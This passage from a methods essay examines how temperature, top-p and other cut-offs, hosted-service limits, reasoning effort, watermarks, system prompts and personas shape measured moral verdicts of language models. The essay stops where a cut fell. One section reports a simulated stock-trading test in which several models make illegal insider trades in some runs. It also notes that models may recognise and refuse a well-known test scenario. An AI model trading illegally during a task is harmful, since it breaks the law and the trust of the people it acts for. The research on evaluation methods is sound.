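The one-token formula is a fair approximation when most answers open with the verdict. In the earlier version of Abe's case, 85% of answers opened with "Permissible" or "Wrong", and the rest began with "It is" before giving the verdict. The total for "permissible" across both openings was 0.69 at T = 1. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token raises it to 0.84, while applying the one-token formula to the total gives 0.83.

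The approximation becomes unreliable as the text before the verdict gets longer. If an answer has 100 tokens of reasoning and the most likely token has a probability of 0.95 at every step, only 0.6% of answers follow the most likely path throughout at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the chance of leaving the path at any one step falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and 76% of answers follow it throughout. Sampling at a low temperature therefore returns many copies of nearly the same argument, instead of the many different arguments returned at T = 1, and the tally reflects the verdict that one argument reaches.

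Current models often reason at length before they answer. Even with light reasoning settings, the models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* averaged from 33 tokens of reasoning per question (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 2,639 (Qwen3.5-397B). When a model writes 2,639 tokens before its verdict, the log-odds of the verdict at one temperature are little help in predicting the log-odds at another.

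### A temperature sweep on one dilemma

Libert and colleagues ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 on a published test in which the model acts as a simulated stock trader and must decide whether to trade illegally on inside information. They switched top-p off and did 300 runs at each temperature. The verdict here is an action, and the violation rate is the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade.

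DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, after which the rate declined. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at T = 0 to about 30% at T = 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as T rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused throughout, with rates indistinguishable from zero.

The one-token formula does not fit these curves. If a single token settled Qwen's decision, a violation rate of 30% at T = 1 would imply about 6% at T = 0.3. Libert and colleagues report that over half of the increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3, which puts the rate at T = 0.3 above roughly 16%. For Mistral, a rate of 59% at T = 1 would imply 97% at T = 0.1, but the observed rate never exceeded 76%. In a two-way choice, the frequency of a minority verdict should rise steadily towards 50% as the temperature rises, but DeepSeek's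 violation rate peaked at T = 0.6 and then fell. (The true rate at the peak may not be above 50%, since the 95% interval for the observed 53.3% of 300 runs goes from 48% to 59%.) One would expect these shapes if the models write some text before they act and temperature changes which reasoning they follow.

The three models with no violations provide much weaker evidence about temperature than they seem to. After 300 runs with no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Under the one-token formula, a 1% rate at T = 1 shrinks at lower temperatures, so a sweep from 0 to 1 could hardly have shown an effect in these models. Only temperatures above 1 would have tested their unanimity. Libert and colleagues also point out that the models may have learned to recognise and refuse this scenario, which had been public since 2023.

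Whether the 48-point difference is real depends on how much the rate varies at a fixed temperature. Libert and colleagues repeated the test six times with 300 runs each and found that results at a fixed temperature varied by 3 to 10 points. The paper does not specify what the 3 to 10 points measure. If they are the gap between the highest and lowest of the six repeats, chance alone accounts for them, because with a true rate near 50% that gap averages about 7 points and stays below 12 points 95% of the time. If they are standard deviations, the upper end is more than three times the binomial standard error, which is at most 2.9 points for 300 runs, and something else must be adding noise, such as changes in the service between repeats.

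Binomial error has a harder time explaining why run-to-run variation did not shrink at low temperatures. If the repeats covered DeepSeek and Qwen, their variation should have shrunk, because their violation rates at T = 0 were close to zero. With a true rate of 1.7%, the highest and lowest of six runs would differ by about 2 points on average. There may therefore be some extra noise at low temperatures. Either way, DeepSeek's 48-point range and Qwen's 28-point range are far too large to be noise. It is less certain that Mistral's 17-point range reflects a real effect. Chance would usually keep eleven rates of this size within about 12 points of one another, but extra noise of several points could account for the rest.

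Details that should not matter influenced these models more than temperature did. Libert and colleagues also ran the models at a fixed temperature of 0.7 while changing details such as the company's name, the format and the wording. DeepSeek's rate varied by 70.7 points between versions, Mistral's by 71.3 and Qwen's by 48.7.

### Why some studies found little effect

Several studies of moral questions report that temperature makes little difference. Their results are compatible with a 48-point shift in verdict frequency on a single question, because most of them measured something else.

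Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models play a teacher and rate how well various descriptions fitted them, answering only with a number on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked each question ten times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1 and kept the most common answer. They then averaged these answers over groups of questions and rounded the result to the nearest half point. They concluded that temperature had "limited influence" on personality scores, but keeping only the most common answer discards nearly everything that temperature changes. The one-token formula predicts their result for any model, because temperature never changes which token is the most likely. If a model splits 80/20 at T = 1, the majority answer is still the single most common one in 97% of ten-answer tallies.

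The same team found more variation in a test of harmful replies, where human experts judged one response to each of 100 prompts per model. As the temperature rose, the rate of harmful replies fell in some models, stayed high in others and rose and fell unevenly in a few. With 100 responses, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 points, so chance probably explains some of the unevenness.

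Averages can also hide the effect of temperature. If a model gives verdict A 80% of the time on one dilemma and 20% of the time on another, its average is 50% at every temperature, even though both frequencies move by 14 points when T falls to 0.5. Similarly, ratings spread symmetrically around 3 still average 3 when a lower temperature narrows the spread. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* compares average ratings of utilitarian statements at T = 0.5, after the models have reasoned about each one, and reports in a footnote that results at temperature zero show no relevant differences. This supports the benchmark's averages but gives little information about individual questions. The role-play study found that, in the same models, the steadiness of repeated ratings fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while the differences between characters' average ratings changed only moderately.

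A third explanation is that models give the same answer nearly every time to many test questions. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave four models 472 two-option scenarios in Chinese at five temperatures from 0 to 1. For every model, the choices at any two temperatures matched at least 79% of the time, and they concluded that temperature did not have a substantial influence.

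These match rates measure how often two single answers coincide, and they allow for more variation than the conclusion suggests. Gemini's choices at T = 0 and T = 1 matched on 92% of scenarios. If the choice at T = 0 is the model's most probable answer, that answer has an average probability of 92% at T = 1. That average could come from a 92/8 split on every scenario. It could also come from complete agreement on 84% of scenarios and an even split on the other 16%, or about 76 scenarios. On those 76, the model would give the same verdict every time at T = 0 but each verdict half the time at T = 1, despite the high overall match rate.

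In the same paper, Liu and colleagues asked each question three times without changing the settings. ChatGPT made the same choice all three times on 89% of scenarios, which implies that any two of its answers match about 93% of the time. Its answers at T = 0.75 and T = 1 also matched 93% of the time, so changing the temperature made no more difference than asking again, and the comparison between temperatures can reveal little.

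ChatGLM, the least consistent of the four models, does not fit the one-token formula. Its choices at T = 0 matched its choices at T = 0.25 on only 81% of scenarios, barely more than the 79% that matched at T = 1. At T = 0.25 a single-token choice should be almost deterministic unless the options are nearly tied, so much of ChatGLM's inconsistency probably came from something other than temperature. The models also rated how firm each choice was from 1 to 3. For three of the four, these ratings generally matched less often across temperatures than the choices did. ChatGPT's ratings at T = 0 and T = 1, for example, matched on 68% of scenarios, while its choices matched on 94%.

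*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam et al., 2024) compared repetition with rewording. For each of 500 moral questions, the researchers collected five answers to the same wording and one answer to each of five paraphrases, at a range of temperatures. Another model wrote down the rule of thumb behind each answer, and answers with more similar rules scored as more consistent. As temperature rose, consistency fell among answers to the same wording but hardly changed among answers to the paraphrases. The researchers concluded that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and does not depend on temperature.

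A simpler explanation for the flat result for paraphrases is that different wordings already lead to different answers at T = 0, so random sampling adds little further disagreement. This is easier to see with verdicts than with rules of thumb. Suppose a question has five wordings. At T = 1, four of them lead to verdict A 80% of the time and the fifth leads to A 20% of the time. At T = 0, the four always give A and the fifth always gives B, so 6 of the 10 possible pairs of wordings agree, or 60%. At T = 1, the expected agreement is 54%. Two answers to the same wording agree 100% of the time at T = 0 and 68% of the time at T = 1. Bonagiri and colleagues are right that lowering the temperature does not make a model consistent across wordings. But in their own results, temperature does change how much answers to the same wording vary, which is what a verdict frequency measures.

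### Temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by the temperature, so decoding software normally uses greedy decoding instead. A model that gives "permissible" a probability of 0.51 and a model that gives it 0.99 then produce the same tally, 20 out of 20. Their scores still differ, but greedy decoding uses only their ranking. At T = 0.1 the tallies differ again, because the 51/49 model splits about 60/40 while the 99/1 model is effectively unanimous.

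A unanimous tally at T = 0 is therefore no evidence that a model is certain. The unanimous verdict may not even be the model's most probable one overall. In the example with four openings, greedy decoding always gives "permissible", the less common verdict at T = 1. Rewording the question can also reveal the uncertainty, since a small change in scores is enough to reverse a 51/49 choice and so switch every answer. To measure uncertainty at T = 0, an experimenter needs to use the token probabilities or vary the wording.

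Answers still vary at T = 0. If decoding were fully deterministic, every violation rate in the insider-trading test would be 0% or 100% at that setting. But at T = 0, DeepSeek made the illegal trade in 5.3% of its 300 runs (about 16) and Qwen in 1.7% (about 5). Mistral's rate was between 59% and 76% at every temperature, so at least 24% of its runs at T = 0 did not end in the illegal trade.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* shows less variation on a wider range of questions, with verdicts changing on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios per configuration. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 ran at T = 0, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran at their providers' default settings, so this range does not isolate variation at T = 0. The models also chose one of six labels for the ethical theory behind each verdict, and this label changed on 4 to 22 scenarios.

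Neither study traces the cause, but a likely one is rounding in the servers' arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split the sums inside a language model among thousands of parallel units, and the order can differ between runs. Servers also process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides the work. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on what other requests the server is handling.

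These rounding differences change the output only when the two leading tokens have such similar scores that a tiny error can switch their order. Every later token then depends on the new choice, so the verdict may change. In a one-word answer this can happen only once, and only on nearly tied dilemmas, but an answer with hundreds of tokens of reasoning has hundreds of places where it can happen. This may be why variation at T = 0 shows up clearly in agents that write before they act. Rounding alone seems unlikely to explain a rate like Mistral's, because a near-tie would have to affect a large share of runs. Other possible explanations include a service that replaces zero with a small positive temperature or sends requests to machines with different software.

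An experimenter who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove most of the variation at T = 0 by processing one request at a time with fixed software. A user of a hosted service cannot control how requests are batched, so a single answer at T = 0 is still one draw from a distribution, though usually a narrow one. Estimating that distribution requires asking the question repeatedly, as at any other temperature.

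## Top-p, other cut-offs, and settings the user cannot change

Without a cut-off, every verdict has some chance of appearing at any temperature above zero. Common cut-offs such as top-p, top-k and min-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw, so a verdict that depends on a removed token can never appear, even at temperature 1. Experimenters can set these cut-offs freely on open models, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let users change the temperature of many recent models.

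### How top-p removes a verdict

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to stop models from writing incoherent text. GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, drifted into gibberish when it sampled each token from the whole vocabulary. They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together turn up often. If the tail has a total probability of 1% at each step, 63% of 100-token answers contain at least one token from it.

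At each step, top-p works as follows:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
2. Add up their probabilities in that order, and stop as soon as the total reaches p.
3. Set the probability of every remaining token to zero.
4. Divide the probabilities of the kept tokens by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model answers a moral question with one of two tokens, A for "permissible" and B for "wrong", and top-p is 0.9. If the split is 89/11, A falls short of 0.9, so the software keeps B as well and the split stays at 89/11. If the split is 92/8, A reaches 0.9 alone, so the software removes B and the split becomes 100/0.

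The cut-off therefore turns a three-point difference between two models into an eleven-point difference in their tallies. It also lowers one model's entropy from 0.40 bits to 0, while the other's stays at 0.50.

Drawing more samples cannot recover the verdict that top-p removed. After 100 identical answers from the 92/8 model at top-p 0.9, the Wilson interval for the probability of "permissible" runs from 0.96 to 1. This interval contains the verdict probability at that setting, which is exactly 1, but excludes the model's own next-token probability of 0.92.

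Top-p removes individual tokens, and several tokens can express the same verdict. Suppose "Wrong" has a probability of 0.88, "Permissible" 0.07 and "permissible" 0.05. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two and drops the third, which changes the split between the wrong and permissible verdicts from 88/12 to 93/7. A verdict the model can spell in many ways loses more to the cut-off than a verdict with one spelling.

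### Top-k and min-p

Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2 or more, it does not change the 89/11 or 92/8 split. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding and makes both unanimous. When there are more verdicts than k, it can remove a verdict that is almost as likely as one it keeps. With k = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 become 0.51, 0.49 and 0. Holtzman and colleagues object to any fixed k because the number of sensible next words varies, from one or two in some places to tens or hundreds in others.

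Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) credits the rule to a 2025 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a min-p of 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the rule removes tokens below 0.08. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the cut-off falls to 0.005 and many more tokens remain.

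For the 89/11 split, a min-p of 0.1 sets the floor at 0.089 and keeps the minority verdict. For the 92/8 split, it sets the floor at 0.092 and removes the minority verdict. In a two-way choice, a min-p of 0.1 behaves almost exactly like a top-p of 0.9, except that it removes the minority verdict once the majority's probability passes 90.9% instead of 90%.

| Cut-off | 89/11 becomes | 92/8 becomes |
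|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 89/11 | 100/0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 89/11 | 92/8 |
| Top-k 2 or more | 89/11 | 92/8 |
| Top-k 1 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 89/11 | 100/0 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 89/11 | 92/8 |

Top-p and min-p differ more when there are many verdicts. If five verdicts have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, a top-p of 0.9 removes the last one, while a min-p of 0.1 keeps all five.

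### Why the order of settings matters

When an experimenter sets both a temperature and a cut-off, the order in which the software applies them can change the result. For example, suppose a model splits 80/20 between two verdicts at T = 1, and the experimenter sets T = 0.5 and top-p 0.9. If the software applies temperature first, the split becomes 94/6. The leading verdict alone then exceeds the 0.9 cut-off, so top-p removes the other and the tally is 100/0. If the software applies top-p first, the leading verdict has only 0.80, so both verdicts remain and temperature changes the split to 94/6.

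If the sampler applies temperature before top-p, a top-p of 0.9 keeps both verdicts only if the odds favoring the more likely one at T = 1 are below 9^T. The table shows the most uneven split at T = 1 that meets this condition, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Temperature | Temperature first | Top-p first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55/45 | 90/10 |
| 0.4 | 71/29 | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 75/25 | 90/10 |
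| 0.7 | 82/18 | 90/10 |
| 1 | 90/10 | 90/10 |
| 2 | 99/1 | 90/10 |

If temperature is applied before a top-p cut-off of 0.9, a model at T = 0.1 that favours a verdict by only 56/44 will give it every time. A min-p cut-off of 0.1 has a similar effect, but it removes the other verdict once the odds pass 10 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. The order makes no difference to top-k, because temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens.

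Common libraries differ on whether they apply temperature before or after top-p. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's software, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default. The default is the reverse in llama.cpp, which people often use to run models on their own computers. Two laboratories could therefore run the same open model with the same T and top-p, and one could get 100/0 while the other gets 94/6. A paper that reports T and top-p but not the software leaves the order unclear.

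An experimenter who does not know whether temperature or top-p is applied first can test this with a one-token question that splits about 80/20 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 and top-p 0.9, 100 answers should include about six minority verdicts if top-p comes first, and none if temperature does. If top-p comes first, the chance of seeing no minority verdicts is about 0.2%.

The order matters even more above T = 1, where an experimenter might look for doubt in a model whose answers all agree. Applying temperature first flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps far more tokens. At one step in a story written by Llama-3.1-8B, Roush and colleagues found that a top-p of 0.9 kept 4 tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B solved none of 100 software problems at T = 2 with top-p, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. A moral argument sampled this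 way would probably be just as garbled.

Choosing the tokens before applying temperature stopped the collapse for min-p and two newer rules. But in that order, a high temperature can't restore unlikely verdicts that the cut-off has already removed. For example, a min-p of 0.1 removes "wrong" if the model gives it a probability of 1%. For questions with one-token answers, an experimenter can avoid the problem by switching off all cut-offs and counting only the tokens that stand for a verdict.

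### Cut-offs in longer answers

When a model writes an argument before its verdict, the cut-off applies to every token of the argument. Top-p can then change which verdict is more common, which it cannot do when each verdict is a single token. In the earlier example with four openings, "Yes" (0.4) leads to "permissible" and the other three (0.2 each) lead to "wrong", so without a cut-off the verdict is "wrong" 60% of the time. A top-p of 0.75 keeps "Yes" and two of the other openings, so each verdict appears half the time. A top-p of 0.5 keeps "Yes" and one other opening, so the verdict is "permissible" 67% of the time.

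A top-p of 0.9 removes at most 10% of the probability at each token, but it can remove far more than 10% of the verdicts, because small chances add up over a long answer. Suppose a model argues for "permissible" in ten sentences. Each sentence opens with "Also" 92% of the time and with "However" 8% of the time, and any "However" leads to the verdict "wrong". Without a cut-off, 57% of the answers end in "wrong". With a top-p of 0.9, "However" never appears, so no answer ends in "wrong". If the chance of "However" were 11% instead, 69% of the answers would end in "wrong", and top-p would change nothing because "Also" alone would fall short of 0.9. Real arguments don't follow such a simple pattern.

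Cut-offs leave little choice at most steps, even at T = 1. Across ten open models writing long texts, Roush and colleagues found that a top-p of 0.9 kept a median of two tokens per step and a min-p of 0.1 kept a median of one, so at least half of the min-p steps were not random. The next word was probably obvious at most of these steps, such as at the end of a set phrase, but the same rule also applies where the next word could change the direction of an argument.

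There is less reason to use a cut-off with current models than there was with GPT-2. At T = 1, coding agents based on Qwen3.5-9B solved 46% of 50 problems both with a top-p of 0.9 and with no cut-off. Fifty problems are too few to rule out a modest difference, and fixing code is a different task from moral argument, but the result suggests that an experimenter can switch top-p off at T = 1, as Libert and colleagues did in their insider-trading test, without getting many nonsensical answers. Switching it off is the safer choice for measuring verdict frequencies, because a cut-off can remove verdicts but cannot restore variation lost in chat tuning.

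### Which settings a researcher can still change

On hosted models, the company decides which settings a user may change, and Anthropic has narrowed the choice in steps. It told users of Claude Opus 4.1, launched in August 2025, to set either temperature or top-p but not both (*Release Notes*, 2025). AWS gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in *Request and Response*, a guide to the Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. An experimenter cannot combine the two settings on these models, so the order in which they are applied does not matter.

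Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, users could no longer change temperature, top-p or top-k. A user's post from April 2026, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that any non-default value returns an error. Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude API* (2026), a guide that cites Anthropic's documentation, says that Opus 4.8 has the same restriction. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes record that the company removed the three settings from its Python software in August, and that using them can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October.

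A few older Claude models still seem to accept non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the effect of such values only for Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The list is likely to shrink, since Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026.

OpenAI's reasoning models have a similar limit. Huang reports that services for reasoning models reject temperatures other than 1, and left the temperature field blank for every Claude and GPT model, which gives the default of 1. Google's Gemini models appear less restricted. Huang set a temperature of 1 explicitly for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used a temperature of zero for Gemini 3 Flash.

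Even with a default temperature of 1, an experimenter may not be sampling from the full distribution, because the service may also apply a default top-p. A default top-p of 0.95 would turn a 96/4 split into 100/0 without the experimenter changing any setting. Such a default could also explain some of the 40% of repeated prompts on which Huang's models gave the same rating every time.

Repeated answers can reveal a hidden cut-off. With a top-p of 0.9, the more likely verdict in a two-way choice between single tokens can never have a probability between 0.90 and 1. An experimenter could ask many such questions, several hundred times each, and record the more common verdict's share of the answers to each question. If many shares were exactly 1 and many were just below 0.90, but almost none fell between about 0.93 and 1, the service would probably be applying a cut-off.

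Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many developers' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for these models. A temperature sweep on these models through OpenRouter would run without error and draw answers from the same distribution at every setting. A researcher could easily publish this as evidence that temperature has no effect on the model's moral verdicts.

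### Reasoning effort and watermarks

On the newest Claude models, the main setting left to the user is effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users cannot switch reasoning off on this model. Its default effort is medium, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high, and it tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. A request that doesn't set the effort therefore produces different amounts of reasoning on the two models.

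The requested effort is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. Huang found no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of low-effort calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60.5% of those to GPT-5.6-Luna. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, the median call used seven. Researchers therefore need to record the number of reasoning tokens in each answer as well as the effort setting.

Reasoning can narrow the spread of verdicts much as a lower temperature does. Huang measured how abruptly each model's yes/no answers switch as its graded stance on a dilemma moves from one side to the other. Although all calls used T = 1, the width of this transition ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 on a stance scale from −1 to 1. In a check on an open model, the width fell by about half when the model reasoned first. Using the same temperature for every model therefore does not make their verdict frequencies equally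 sensitive to how strongly the models lean.

Anthropic's text watermark could also affect repeated sampling. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the random number used to choose between equally suitable words now comes from a secret key and the few preceding words. Repeated samples of one prompt all start after the same words. If the key and those words fully determined the choice, every answer would open the same way, and 20 answers might amount to far fewer than 20 independent draws.

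Anthropic's explanation does not cover this case. According to Anthropic, the watermark acts only on low-stakes word choices. A one-word verdict may therefore escape it, although the reasoning before a verdict contains many such choices. Anthropic reports no effect on the content of Claude's answers in internal tests. Google DeepMind, which developed the underlying method, found no significant difference in users' ratings, but ratings across many prompts would not show whether repeated answers to one prompt had become more alike.

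The watermark also complicates temperature sweeps on the older Claude models that still allow them. Anthropic warns that text from these models may not carry the watermark at non-default temperatures. Only the answers at T = 1 might then be watermarked, so a difference between them and the other answers could come from the temperature or the watermark.

### Comparing models with different settings

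These restrictions make it hard to compare models from different companies at any temperature except 1. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* did not run every model at temperature zero, partly because Anthropic did not allow it with reasoning switched on. Comparing one model with and without reasoning still makes sense, since its temperature stayed the same. But Claude ran at its default temperature and Gemini at zero, so a difference between their results could come from the models, the temperatures, or both.

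The study took the majority verdict of three samples. If a model's verdicts split 80/20 at T = 1, the less common verdict would be the majority about 10% of the time, and if they split 60/40, about 35% of the time. At T = 0, a model that answers directly would nearly always give its most likely verdict. The settings could therefore have caused some of the disagreements among the five models, which differed on 21 scenarios when they answered without reasoning. They probably caused few, because the models rarely changed their verdicts between samples.

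Using T = 1 throughout, as Huang did, avoids this problem, but older results remain hard to repeat. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured self-disagreement at T = 0.4, and nobody can run that test on Claude Opus 4.8. For one-word answers, a researcher could collect verdicts at T = 1 and convert the frequencies with the one-token formula. For example, 14 of 20 would become about 89% at T = 0.4. This estimate is rough because the conversion also magnifies sampling error. The formula does not apply to a model such as Opus 5.5, which can always reason before it answers, so researchers cannot use its T = 1 frequencies to work out what would happen at a lower temperature.

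## System prompts and other text around the question

Temperature and top-p act on scores that the model has already computed. A system prompt changes the scores, because the model computes them from its whole input. Adding one therefore produces a different distribution of answers, and no formula can convert between the two. A verdict frequency describes a model together with all the text around the question, including text that the experimenter did not write and may not know about.

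When a single token determines the verdict, the more likely verdict depends on the sign of L, the raw score of "permissible" minus that of "wrong". Temperature only divides L, so it cannot change which verdict is more likely. Added text, such as a system prompt, can change the sign of L and reverse the order.

Temperature also changes the measured effect of added text. Suppose L is 0.3 with no system prompt and −0.2 with one. At T = 1, the frequency of "permissible" falls from 57% to 45%. At T = 0.1, it falls from 95% to 12%. If L instead falls by the same amount from 3 to 2.5, the frequency falls from 95% to 92% at T = 1 and stays at almost 100% at T = 0.1. A low temperature exaggerates the effect of a system prompt on nearly tied dilemmas and hides it on the others, so two studies of the same prompt can reach different conclusions about whether it matters.

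### The chat template and the system prompt

A chat-tuned model receives its input as one continuous text. Software assembles this text with a *chat template*, which marks each message as the system prompt, the user's question or an earlier answer, and adds a final marker that opens the model's turn. Chat tuning teaches the model to respond differently to text in different roles, so the effect of an instruction can depend on which message contains it as well as on its wording.

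This probably explains why so many of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions to the system prompt. They also tested four models on 1,200 versions of their Reddit stories under three protocols. Two protocols included instructions and a fixed set of verdicts, and the third gave the model only the story. Verdicts under the two protocols with instructions matched 67.6% of the time, although repeated runs with nothing changed gave different verdicts on only 4% to 13% of stories. Agreement fell to 35.7% when the third protocol was included. Part of that drop comes from sorting the free-text replies into verdicts, which two people often did differently.

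*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested how the content of the system prompt affects how often models change their verdicts when they debate moral cases in pairs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the rate was 9.4% with the original prompt, 6.2% with a "balanced" one and 18.4% with an "adversarial" one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 11.5%, 12.9% and 15.4%. The adversarial prompt raised the rate in both pairings, but the balanced prompt had no consistent effect. These rates measure how readily models abandon a verdict during debate, so a prompt could double them without changing how often each verdict appears in a first answer.

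There is little evidence on whether the most familiar system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", gives different moral verdicts from no system prompt. Huang sent a version of this line only to the two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed sharply with the other models on several dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others. On one of these, based on events in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average across models was −0.67. The line alone cannot explain this, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the same line and scored −0.73. But the main study includes no run of either model without the line, so its effect is unknown.

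*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) suggests that rewording a system prompt matters less than changing its meaning. Models predicted how 100 people would answer survey questions, given half of each person's answers. Four differently worded system prompts that described the model as a "consistent survey respondent" gave similar results. When the prompt specified an inconsistent respondent instead, the models' predictions matched the people's answers less often than chance would. The study used survey questions rather than moral dilemmas, and an average over 100 people can hide shifts on individual questions.

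### Instructions to answer in one word

Many studies specify the form of the model's answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows a model two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asks for only the number of the worse one, so that the answer will be a single token that is easy to sort into a verdict. But the instruction may also change the verdict, because the model has to express it through a particular word or symbol.

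Huang found a large effect of this kind. The models answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning tended to answer "no" to both. With "yes" listed first, its answers favoured the same course about 91 percentage points more often when the favourable answer was "no" than when it was "yes". Twenty runs of each question could therefore give unanimous but opposite results, against the course when asked about approval and for it when asked about opposition.

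The exact size of this gap is uncertain because Huang's software could decode complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons. The gap fell to 22 points when the model reasoned before answering.

Models can give a clear verdict without a one-word format. When the models in Huang's study stated their decision in their own words, 97.5% of 23,035 answers clearly committed to one course according to both of the models that sorted them. The two sorting models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The resulting stances correlated with the tested models' graded ratings at 0.87 in the median configuration.

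Free-text replies were harder to sort in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study than in Huang's, probably because they used five verdicts and gave the model only the story, while Huang offered two courses of action and asked for a decision. One of Huang's free-text prompts adds "You must decide" at the start, which discourages hesitation. Some experimenters also forbid replies that begin "As an AI", which can change the count by turning refusals into verdicts.

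### Personas

A persona is a description of a character for the model to play. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measured how much 100 personas changed the moral ratings of 15 models. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a set of 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each prompt contained one persona and one question for the model to rate from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each question ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

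They calculated two measures for each model. *Moral robustness* is the inverse of the spread between repeats, which is the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each persona and question, averaged over all personas and questions. *Moral susceptibility* is the spread between personas, which is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings for each question, averaged over the questions. The table converts robustness back into the spread between repeats, so that both measures are in rating points.

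| Model | Spread between repeats | Spread between personas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.036 | 0.81 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.069 | 0.82 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 1.04 | 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.078 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2 |

In every model, answers varied more between personas than between repeats. Sampling noise explains little of the variation between personas, because even DeepSeek V3's average for a persona has a standard error of only about 0.1 points. The ratio of persona spread to repeat spread would be lower at a temperature of 1 than at the study's 0.1.

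Across the 15 models, robustness (how steady a model's ratings are over repeated answers) and susceptibility (how much they change with the persona) had a correlation of −0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same rating all ten times, but changing the persona shifted its ratings about as much as Grok 4's. A researcher who sampled Claude with only one persona would conclude that its moral ratings were fixed.

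Some personas changed the ratings much more than others. One raised the average rating for authority from 2.55 with no persona to 4.58, and for purity from 1.95 to 4.40. The researchers chose this persona as an example because its effect was large, so typical shifts are smaller.

The researchers suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because susceptibility varied little between models and did not clearly differ between model families. The evidence is weak. Family explained 54% of the variation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With 15 models in six families, random grouping would explain about 36% on average, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between families.

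Differences between personas don't measure moral uncertainty, because a model should give different ratings when it plays a strict traditionalist and a carefree rebel. Pooling the answers of all 100 personas would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear very unsure, although its ratings hardly varied within any one persona.

### Text that clients add unseen

An experimenter can also send moral questions through a command-line client, a program that developers use to work with a model from a text terminal. These clients add their own text to each request. Huang intercepted the requests of three clients in their default settings:

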